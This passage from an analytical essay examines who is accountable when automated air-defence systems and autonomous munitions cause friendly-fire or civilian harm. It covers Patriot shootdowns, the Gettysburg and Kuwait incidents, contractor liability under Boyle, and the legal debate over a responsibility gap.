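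One of the eight factors, the missing Mode 1 codes, may not have affected the outcome. If a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, loading the codes would have made no difference on this flight. The board counted the missing codes because they increased the probability of the accident. The stricter test used in the Qantas investigation also requires that a factor probably changed the outcome. An inquiry should say which test it is applying, or readers will assume that every listed factor was a cause of that particular accident.

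### How long the crew had to decide

The British board found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, by US Army Research Laboratory researcher Hawley (2007), puts the time at less than ten seconds. Neither source explains its figure, and the two may measure different intervals. For example, the minute could start when the object first appeared as a missile, and the ten seconds when the crew had finished their checks.

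Whether the crew had a minute or less than ten seconds to decide matters because the board also concluded that, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew trained to expect false alarms might have held fire long enough if it had a minute, but with less than ten seconds, better training would have helped much less and fixing the classification criteria would have been more promising. Investigators should therefore publish when the decision started and ended, not just how long it took.

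### The F/A-18 and the attack on a Patriot battery

In early April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes a technical problem that could cause this mistake. When several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a "ghost track," the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.

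A ghost track would be a different kind of error from the one that killed the Tornado's crew. The computer misinterpreted the Tornado's real descent toward the battery, whereas a ghost track is a false flight path. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have helped the F/A-18, and a test with a single radar could not have revealed the problem. Engineers would have had to test several batteries together, positioned as they would be in a war.

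In a third incident, about a week before the F/A-18 was lost, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt. According to Ding, the battery's radar had locked on to the F-16. The Defense Science Board says the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile system.

### Two shootdowns among millions of observations

The Defense Science Board pointed out that 41,000 sorties and about 60 Patriot fire units gave the system possibly millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Even a very improbable error could therefore lead to a shootdown. During the same war, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Hawley adds the two friendly aircraft, for a total of 11 engagements by US units.

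The two shootdowns look extremely rare or alarmingly common, depending on the total used for comparison:

| Total used for comparison | Size of the total | Rate of shootdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, if every fire unit observed every sortie once | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.23 million |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Engagements by US Patriot units | 11 | 18 percent |

The first row is only a rough guide. No fire unit could see the whole area of operations, but a unit could observe the same aircraft many times.

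A rate always depends on the choice of exposure, but these two rates also measure different probabilities. The 1 in 20,500 estimates the chance that Patriot would shoot down a friendly flight. The 18 percent estimates the chance that a target was friendly, given that Patriot had engaged it. Using the first number to reassure a crew about to fire would be a form of the prosecutor's fallacy.

The 18 percent is also imprecise because there were so few engagements. Treating all 11 as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 percent. Ding gives a rate of 25 percent, or 3 out of 12, because he includes the F-16 incident. But the aircraft did the firing in that incident, so including it is little help in estimating how often a Patriot crew would hit the wrong target.

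The published findings mention no rate of friendly losses that officials had accepted before the war. Without one, investigators cannot test whether two shootdowns were too many. If officials had accepted one error per million observations, they should have expected about two shootdowns, and investigators could have asked whether anyone had worked out what that rate meant for 41,000 flights.

### A system built for a different war

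The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq. The protocol was largely automatic, and crews learned to trust the software, as they would need to during a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every missile that Patriot engaged.

This ratio affects how often the software's missile reports are wrong. Suppose the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 10,000 sorties and correctly identifies every real missile. In a war with 41,000 sorties and nine missiles, it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so 31 percent of its reports would be wrong. If the enemy fired 900 missiles instead, the same four or so false reports would be less than half a percent of the total. A crew that always trusted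 the computer would rarely fire at the wrong target in the second war, but nearly a third of its targets in the first would be friendly aircraft.

The software would be equally accurate in both wars, so a test that measured only its error rate per aircraft would not reveal the difference. The flaw is the assumption about how many aircraft and missiles the crew would encounter.

More human involvement can also weaken missile defense. The force whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas. The Defense Science Board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. A crew that waits longer to identify an aircraft may also wait longer to fire at a missile, so an inquiry that recommends a delay should estimate how many missiles would get through.

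The board admitted that it often had too little data to establish exactly what had failed, but it identified three shortcomings: Mode 4 IFF was unreliable, air-defense systems shared information poorly, and Patriot's operating concept did not suit the war. The IFF problem had already appeared in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it permanently.

The public has even less evidence to work with, because the board's full report is classified. Hawley also cites classified reports from the official boards of inquiry. Outsiders can compare the investigations' conclusions, but often not the evidence behind them.

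### Why crews trusted the computer

In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air-defense center asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the performance of Patriot crews. He was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation." Hawley and his colleagues read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed experts and watched crews train.

They concluded that the crews' errors stemmed from decisions made years earlier. As engineers added automation, the operators' main job changed from controlling the system to supervising it, but their training still emphasized routine drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to Hawley, Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system "without question."

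Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify targets. Later software updates did not fully correct the problem, and operator training did not cover it, so crews could not be expected to catch these errors. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the computer's mistakes, but nobody had tested this.

The study is consistent with CENTCOM's finding that the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado followed procedure. A crew can follow procedure and still shoot down a friendly aircraft if they are trained to trust a computer that is known to make mistakes. A finding of no negligence is therefore very little help in predicting whether the next crew will do the same.

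However, the study is vulnerable to hindsight bias. The general wanted to know how the Army had got into a situation where such incidents were almost inevitable, and Hawley's team worked backward from two known accidents. The team tried to guard against the bias, but did not compare the crews involved with similar crews who had recognized a false alarm.

A later test provides evidence that does not rely on hindsight. By 2006, the Army was testing a major software update meant to correct problems from the Iraq war, and mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that cause them, were still far too common. But Hawley also reports that the crews were badly trained, and he warns that poor training makes it impossible to tell whether a bad result comes from the equipment or the people using it. The test therefore showed that the crew and system together were still unsafe, but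 not how much of the danger came from the software.

How the Army classified a problem also affected whether anyone fixed it. When a test revealed an equipment fault, the program manager had to provide a plan to correct it, but training problems carried no similar requirement. Officials often described problems between operators and the system as training issues to be dealt with later, and most were never addressed. If an inquiry decides that a weapon's design is sound and its operators need better training, it should also name someone who has to provide it.

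### USS Gettysburg

On December 22, 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. US forces had been defending against missiles fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen, and the ship's crew mistook the approaching jet for one of them. Both aviators ejected safely.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The ship had known problems with its IFF system and its data links, which let ships and aircraft share what their sensors detect. The Navy removed the captain from command. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigation also traced the mistake to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, which replacing the captain could not correct.

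Known IFF problems should change how a crew interprets a missing answer. Suppose that a working system fails to get an answer from 2 percent of friendly aircraft, and that missiles never answer. A missing answer is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If the ship's system is faulty and gets no answer from 60 percent of friendly aircraft, that ratio falls to about 1.7, and a missing answer is almost no evidence of a missile. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows why, besides reporting the fault, someone has to tell the crew to stop treating a missing answer as a sign of danger.

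The Tornado crew could not report their IFF fault because they did not know about it. The faults on the Gettysburg were known, so investigators could ask more specifically who decided that the ship could keep defending the fleet with this equipment, and what those people changed to compensate for the faults. The equivalent for the munition would be a maintenance record showing that its position sensor was unreliable on the day of launch.

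### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the night of March 1, 2026, US Eastern time, early in the war between the United States and Iran. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defenses shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff also ruled out enemy fire.

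These statements establish who was responsible for the shots but not which weapon fired them. *The Wall Street Journal* reported, from unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three aircraft. TWZ (2026), a military news website, judged the damage to one of the aircraft consistent with this but could not confirm the report. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* mentions a second publication whose sources also blamed at least one Kuwaiti fighter. But New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said that most people suspected a Patriot battery.

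The two reports from unnamed sources may come from the same early account. Janes, a defense information company, called the claim about a single F/A-18 uncorroborated.

The loss of three aircraft at once is much more likely to have had one shared cause than three independent IFF failures. If each F-15E had an independent 2 percent chance of an IFF failure, the chance that all three would fail on the same flight would be 8 in a million. The Kuwaiti side may have had a faulty IFF system or the wrong codes, or a single pilot may have misidentified the whole group. The American side could also have had a shared cause, for example if ground staff had loaded the same wrong code into all three aircraft. It is also possible that IFF was working but nobody used it before firing.

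Investigators could tell these causes apart by comparing the codes in the surviving equipment, the radio recordings and the data from the aircraft or battery that fired. No such evidence appears to have been published. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, still relied on the March statement for these three aircraft. Because the weapon has not been publicly identified, nobody outside the investigation can say whether software played a part, so the incident is not yet evidence for or against automated air defense.

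A full investigation of a more recent loss is under way but at an even earlier stage. On December 4, 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment was that another US aircraft had incorrectly targeted the F-16 (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*; Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). "Incorrect targeting" could mean a pilot's mistake, a sensor fault, a software error or false information from someone else.

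### How far back an inquiry should look

Ding argues that military inquiries usually concentrate on the crew's last minutes, although engineers and procurement officials may have made the decisive choices years earlier. He suggests this is partly because military operators typically staff the boards of inquiry and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The 153-page official report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system. An RCA engineer had argued in the 1970s that the display should show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA did not add this feature, and the crew later reported that the climbing airliner was descending.

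Ding blames the "waterfall" model of software development, in which officials first fix the requirements and the contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Operators get their main chance to comment near the end, when changes are expensive. According to Ding, this leads to accidents because designers produce confusing displays, do not discover how operators will really use the system, and leave known problems uncorrected when it is too late for a redesign.

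Other theories explain accidents in complicated systems. *Normal accidents* theory holds that some accidents are unavoidable when many parts interact quickly and in unexpected ways. *High-reliability* theory emphasizes experienced operators and an organization that learns from its mistakes. Ding distinguishes his explanation from these two by looking for accidents caused by a known weakness that came from the development process, did not make the system more complex, and could not have been fixed by more training.

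An earlier Patriot failure fits this description. In 1991, a battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long.

The 2003 cases fit Ding's argument less well. Tests had exposed the misclassification problem before the war, and the British board blamed criteria written long before the crew saw the Tornado, both of which support Ding. But the board's published summary does not explain who chose those criteria or mention Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor. An inquiry that stops there has identified a flaw in the specification but not how it arose.

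Several other causes of the Tornado's loss had little to do with Patriot's development. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, and planners had not considered the batteries' positions when they wrote the return procedures. The missing cockpit warning was a design problem in the British aircraft, so a review of acquisition would help explain it only if investigators also examined the Tornado's development.

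Ding accepts that normal accidents theory explains the F/A-18 case better, because the ghost tracks came from a hard-to-predict interaction between radars. He also argues that more experienced operators probably could not have reduced the danger much, since they had so little time and information. The British board's findings count against that argument in the Tornado case. The board thought a short delay would probably have led the computer to reclassify the aircraft, and that a crew with a better picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognize it.

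Hawley reports that Patriot's users had accepted the developers' lack of urgency about misclassification and continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Engineers who asked those users what to change might therefore never have heard about the problem, and would have learned more from the test results.

Ding's comparison is also weak evidence that the waterfall model caused the accidents he describes. He presents three accidents involving systems developed with that model, and one success with a more flexible method, the software that planned flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. But the military typically used the waterfall model, so most systems that never had a serious accident were probably developed with it too. Flight-planning software used for 17 days is also a poor comparison for a missile system, as Ding partly acknowledges when he notes that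 the success was limited to one mission.

His narrower point holds despite these objections. Investigators should find out whether anyone knew about a weakness before the accident and what they did about it, even if the answer is in a contractor's test report from many years earlier. In the munition's case, they would extend the audit of route 5 to any test that cast doubt on the figure of 0.002 and to the person who decided to continue. They should look just as carefully at the day of launch, because different offices could have been responsible for the outdated map and the missing warning to the crew, and correcting one failure would not correct the other.

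## How the finding moves responsibility among designers, testers and commanders

The technical finding helps an inquiry decide whom to question most closely. An intelligence officer may have supplied the outdated map, an engineer may have used it to estimate the risk on route 5, and a senior official may have signed the approval without seeing the map. Months later, a commander chose the target and the day. If a programmer mistyped the cut-off, investigators have to ask why no test caught the error. If the munition drew route 5 as designed, the programmer made no error, and investigators have to ask who accepted the risk.

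### Questions for each group

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) divides responsibility for autonomous weapons among several offices. Unless an exception applies, three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman must approve it. The under secretary for research and engineering also oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and a separate director oversees standards for realistic operational testing. Commanders must use the weapon in line with its design, testing and approval.

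| Finding | Designers and maintainers | Testers | Approvers | Commanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful draw from a sound distribution | Did they disclose every risk they knew of? | Did they confirm the probabilities? | Why was this risk acceptable, and for how many missions? | Why did they choose this place and time? |
| Malfunction | How did the fault arise? | Would a reasonable test have revealed it? | Did they know of unresolved faults? | Did they launch despite a warning? |
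| Deception | Could the weapon check one sensor against another? | Did they try known enemy methods? | Which enemy methods did they expect? | What did they know about jamming nearby? |
| Flawed specification | Who supplied the wrong figure? | Did the tests rely on the same assumption? | Who checked the figure? | Did they keep to the approved conditions? |

If the weapon drew correctly from a sound distribution, its programmers and testers have little to explain. The people who approved the risk have more to explain, because they may have considered the risk of one mission but not the number of missions. At a rate of 1 wrongful harm per 10,000 missions, 30,000 missions would cause three on average, with a 95 percent chance of at least one. Investigators should therefore find out who decided on the number of missions, as well as who accepted the rate. They should also examine where the munitions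 were launched. If the approved rate was an average over many districts, a commander who launched every munition over the most crowded one may have exposed people there to a much higher risk than anyone had accepted.

After a malfunction, investigators can ask how hard the fault would have been to catch beforehand. A thousand runs on a workbench would have exposed the mistyped cut-off, so testers who skipped such an easy check would have a weak excuse. A memory error that appears only in one cold, vibrating unit is much harder to catch, so investigators would look instead at the choice of memory chip and the maintenance records.

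If an enemy deceived the munition, responsibility depends largely on what people could have foreseen. Since the directive requires testing against adaptive adversaries, testers should have tried any spoofing method already common in the area. If pilots had been reporting for weeks that their instruments showed false positions there, the commander must also justify the launch.

In a June 12 letter to the defense secretary, US Senator Gallego (2026) also warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger friendly fire or civilian deaths in the hope that a host country would restrict American access to its bases or airspace. After such a warning, approvers can't assume that an enemy only wants to avoid being hit.

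When the specification appears flawed, investigators should start with the people who wrote and approved it, but they also need to compare the approved conditions with the actual use. For example, if the approval allowed flights only over areas surveyed within the past six months and the commander relied on an older survey, the specification may have been sound and the commander's use of it at fault.

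If the approval set no such limit and families moved in later, investigators can ask who was supposed to watch for the change. The directive requires the armed services and the Pentagon's research and testing offices to monitor for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing. If the intended environment is different enough to fall outside the original approval, the weapon needs a new senior review.

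### State responsibility and individual guilt

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines how the law can hold states and individuals responsible for violations of the laws of war. A state is responsible if one of its agents breaches the state's international obligations. An individual commits a war crime only with a certain state of mind, such as intending to attack civilians or knowing that an attack will cause civilian harm that is excessive for its military advantage. A state can therefore be responsible for harm on route 5 even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

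Harm to civilians does not by itself prove that the state broke the law. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines an automatic defense system at a military base. Villagers flee toward the base at night, carrying machetes to protect themselves from enemy fighters. The system identifies them as a threat, and they do not respond to lights and audio warnings. In one version, human sentries also judge the group hostile and the commander authorizes the attack. In the other, the system fires without separate confirmation.

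Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake of this kind violates the rule against attacking civilians. Some consider the rule purely objective, so the attack is unlawful whatever the commander believed. Others argue that directing an attack at someone involves intent, which a mistake can rule out. Pacholska finds modest support in court decisions and state practice for the view that intent matters. She also notes that states often pay victims without admitting liability, even after obvious violations, so a payment is no evidence either way.

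This disagreement gives the technical finding legal consequences. If the specification was flawed, the approvers wrongly believed that nobody lived under route 5, and the state could argue that this was a reasonable mistake. It could argue the same if an enemy's deception caused the false belief. After a malfunction, it could instead deny that anyone had directed an attack at the people living there.

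If the weapon drew faithfully from a sound distribution, the state cannot use these arguments, because the approvers understood the risk correctly. The state would have to justify the risk itself by showing that the expected harm was not excessive and that it had taken feasible precautions, such as closing route 5 on market days.

For individuals, a major unsettled question is whether being reckless about civilians, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of harming them, is a war crime. Bo and colleagues report continuing disagreement about this. They also note that international law has no agreed definition of the crime of indiscriminate attack and does not make it a crime to fail to take precautions.

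Someone who approves 30,000 missions for a random weapon can be 95 percent sure that it will wrongly harm someone, even though the chance on any one mission is only 0.01 percent. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. On that reading, the approver's near-certainty might not meet the requirement, because it concerns the fleet rather than a particular flight. The commander who launched the harmful flight had good reason to expect that it would not wrongly harm anyone.

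Military discipline requires less proof than a criminal conviction, since a superior can remove an officer for poor judgment alone. But it mainly applies to people in the chain of command, so it is much more likely to affect a ship's captain, as it did after the Gettysburg shootdown, than a contractor's programmer.

### Suing the manufacturer

Victims and their families can also seek damages, but Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, calls immunity in the United States an almost insurmountable hurdle. Victims generally cannot sue the US military over wartime combat, acts in a foreign country, or policy decisions, which probably include the choice of weapons. Contractors also have some legal protection.

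The leading case on contractors is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived the impact when his aircraft crashed into the sea off Virginia, but could not get out and drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that state law cannot make a military contractor liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

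- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

The majority reasoned that choosing a military design involves weighing safety against combat effectiveness, which is the government's job. If juries could second-guess that choice in lawsuits against contractors, the contractors would pass the cost back to the government.

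The result of this test for the munition depends on the finding. If the government approved a 5 percent probability for route 5 and the munition drew the route with that probability, the selector conformed to its specifications. If the cut-off was mistyped, the selector did not conform and the manufacturer would lose this defense, although Human Rights Watch describes a separate immunity for acts in wartime that might still protect it. If the specification was flawed, the manufacturer would be protected unless the government did not know about the houses under route 5 and the manufacturer knew but failed to tell it.

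A contract that only requires a weapon to "avoid harming civilians" leaves the design to the manufacturer, and a court might not consider that wording a reasonably precise specification. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to get officials to sign off on the exact probabilities. The officials' signatures would also help investigators identify who accepted the risk.

In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. According to press reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 445*, a military investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries, among others. In 2007, White's widow sued Raytheon, the system's main contractor, arguing that it was liable as the maker of the missile.

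A federal court in Massachusetts appears to have dismissed the suit in December 2008 after the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Judges can dismiss a case that neither side can argue properly without that evidence. If the suit ended that way, the court never decided whether the Patriot's design was defective.

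In 1991, a federal appeals court had already upheld a dismissal on the same ground in a suit over the weapon systems of the frigate USS Stark, including its automatic Phalanx gun, which had not stopped two Iraqi missiles. A manufacturer can therefore win without showing that it met the conditions in *Boyle*, and the families may never learn whether there was a defect.

Human Rights Watch expects victims to have trouble proving a defect even without immunity, because the software is complex and there may be no comparable weapon to serve as a safer alternative. An approved distribution would make this somewhat easier. An expert with the table of routes could compare it with the four-route version and check the selector against the approved probabilities. But the victims would first have to obtain the table, which the military would probably classify.

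### The dispute over a responsibility gap

Human Rights Watch argues more broadly that there may be nobody to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The machine cannot have criminal intent. Commanders and operators rarely have it either, unless they deliberately misuse the weapon, and programmers may not foresee the act. The law can hold commanders responsible for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, but a machine cannot commit a crime. Even if courts overlooked that problem, a commander might not know what the weapon was about to do, or might be unable to stop it in time. Human Rights Watch concludes that states should ban such weapons.

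Pacholska argues that autonomous weapons do not create a new gap in state responsibility. A commander must still authorize their use in accordance with the laws of war, and the state answers for that decision. In her view, any difficulty comes from older uncertainties in the law, such as the effect of an honest mistake. She makes an exception for hypothetical future weapons that could change their own rules beyond a predetermined framework, and suggests treating those weapons as agents of the state. This exception does not cover a munition with a fixed approved distribution.

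The two positions are partly about different things. Human Rights Watch wants personal accountability because it believes punishing individuals deters future crimes and gives victims a sense of justice. A state does not meet that demand by accepting responsibility and paying compensation.

In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo considers whether programmers could fill part of the responsibility gap. One example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board found failings by both the safety driver and Uber. Prosecutors ended their criminal investigation of the company in 2019 but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Bo sees the case as typical of a tendency to look for responsibility among a system's users rather than its developers.

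Bo's basic test connects a programmer to the harm if the programmer could understand and foresee the risk and if that risk fell within the programmer's duties. The mistyped cut-off probably meets both conditions, since copying the numbers correctly was the programmer's job and the consequences of an error were easy to foresee. The danger to people under route 5 does not meet both if other officials chose the routes and estimated the risks. Bo suggests that the programmer of a learned classifier arguably could not foresee harm caused by someone else mislabeling the training images.

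A causal connection is not enough for a war crime, however. A programmer who mistyped a number did not intend to attack civilians, so a war crimes conviction would be very unlikely. National law can punish carelessly causing a death as negligent homicide, the kind of charge Bo considers for cars.

Human Rights Watch's argument depends heavily on acts that nobody anticipated, and an approved distribution weakens that part of it. The approvers knew that the munition would sometimes fly route 5 and accepted a stated probability, so they cannot claim that the flight itself was unforeseeable. They may still have done nothing unlawful, because the laws of war permit some risk to civilians. In that case, the lack of a guilty person results from a decision to allow the risk, and critics should object to that decision.

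Investigators who attribute the harm to an unlucky draw should also identify who accepted that risk. For example, they should record that the munition selected route 5 at random and that three officials, relying on a particular map, had accepted this route for 5 percent of missions. If they leave out the officials, they blame chance and hide whose judgment to examine. They should also state the expected number of harms over all planned missions, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 per mission sounds much smaller than three expected attacks on the wrong people over 30,000 missions.

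Identifying the approvers may still not lead to a responsible individual. The three officials may have relied on a test report, the testers on the engineer's estimate, and the engineer on the map. Each person may have behaved reasonably given what the others provided. Bo and colleagues regard dividing duties among many people as one of the main obstacles to tracing responsibility, because it is unclear how several small failures add up to one breach. The military could reduce the problem by recording, before the first flight, who is responsible for keeping each probability and risk estimate correct.

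Human Rights Watch also considers a no-fault scheme, in which victims only have to prove that the weapon harmed them. It rejects this as a substitute for accountability because nobody is punished and there is little deterrence. That objection is strong for a flawed specification or a careless malfunction, but much weaker for a faithful draw from a sound distribution, where there may be no fault to punish and victims would otherwise get nothing. Such a scheme would also give the manufacturer and the military less reason to dispute the technical finding.

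### Who would prefer which finding

The people with the most to lose from a finding often hold the evidence for it. The table lists likely interests, which are not evidence that anyone would lie.

| Party | Finding it would probably prefer | Evidence it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Faithful draw or deception | Source code and early test results |
| Testers | Deception by a previously unknown method | Test plans and results |
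| Approvers | A fault in a single unit | The approval file |
| Commander | Malfunction, or a flaw in the specification | Mission file, launch orders and local jamming reports |
| Enemy | A design defect, which could ground the whole fleet | Captured munitions and records of its own jamming |

Competing interests can help an inquiry, because the manufacturer has a reason to look for the commander's mistakes and the commander to look for faults in the product. The danger of a wrong finding is greater when their interests agree. A finding of an unlucky draw could suit nearly everyone on the weapon's own side, because they could then say that the product worked, the testers confirmed the probabilities, the commander followed the rules and the approvers accepted a small risk. Investigators should be especially careful to obtain positive evidence for this finding before accepting it.

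Official findings can differ in emphasis even when no one is concealing anything, as the American and British accounts of the Tornado shootdown did. The public could compare those accounts because both governments had investigated. When a munition harms foreign civilians, their government may have only the wreckage to examine.

A missing log is hard to interpret if its owner has a reason to hide it. Suppose impact destroys 60 percent of logs, whatever caused the flight, and the manufacturer hands over every surviving log that shows a faithful draw but only half of those that show a malfunction. Investigators would then receive no log after 60 percent of faithful draws and 80 percent of malfunctions. A missing log would be only about 1.3 times as probable after a malfunction as after a faithful draw, which makes it very weak evidence of a malfunction.

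With a protected recorder that survives 95 percent of impacts, the log would be missing after 5 percent of faithful draws and 52.5 percent of malfunctions, making a missing log 10.5 times as probable after a malfunction as after a faithful draw. Better recorders therefore preserve more logs and also make a missing log stronger evidence of a malfunction. An even simpler protection is to send the munition's records automatically to an office that did not build, approve or launch it.

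Bo and colleagues think that digital logs and audits could make responsibility easier to trace than it is with conventional weapons. They recommend that states exchange information about how they investigate harmful incidents and that they identify technical features that would make tracing difficult.

Outsiders have trouble finding out even whether an approval file exists. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, DefenseScoop reports. In August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert said the process had started under the new directive, but indicated that the details were classified. An inquiry therefore needs investigators with security clearances, and they should not report to anyone who signed the approval.

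### Current rules on accountability

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, set a September 3 deadline for updating the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision, though it may have issued one without releasing it. The memorandum also requires an annual review, which gives the directive its first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Investigators may therefore have to establish which version applied when officials approved a weapon and which applied when a commander launched it.

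The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable," but that passage concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans, not attacks on the wrong people. The definition of "AI incident response" covers degraded performance and lost data, with technical malfunctions and enemy attacks as examples. A munition that harms people after a faithful draw has performed normally, so an office that applied this definition literally might not treat the harm as an incident.

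The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, it could help investigators by preventing a manufacturer from quietly replacing the faulty route selector after an accident.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for an "urgent military need," as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. After an accident, the notice would show investigators that the review had not taken place and why, but it would not replace the missing examination of route 5.

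The Pentagon's contracts may move more responsibility toward military users. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new policy under which vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. A vendor bound by such a clause could not forbid flights over towns, so the commander would decide whether to allow them. The vendor could still warn the government in writing that the model had not been tested over towns, and would have a reason to do so under the *Boyle* test.

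There is more international agreement on the principle than on how to apply it. In 2019, a group of government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that humans must retain responsibility throughout a weapon's life cycle because accountability cannot pass to machines. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which grew out of the first REAIM summit in 2023, took a similar approach in its 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*. For the munition, this would mean assigning responsibility for the route 5 estimate before launch.

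The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not turn the principle into binding rules. Seven countries had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that negotiators removed the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" in the final hours. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also describes a softened agreement with no commitment to binding rules.

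Castellanos-Jankiewicz had already criticized the expert report prepared for the conference for assigning no responsibility to the companies that build these systems. He also warned that once jamming cuts off a drone, only its operators' decisions before launch remain relevant to liability. For a weapon with an approved distribution, those decisions include the list of routes, their probabilities and the choice of target, and officials could record all of them. The conference created no duty to keep such records or show them to the victims' government, so for now any specific requirement would have to come from national rules or an agreement between the states involved.
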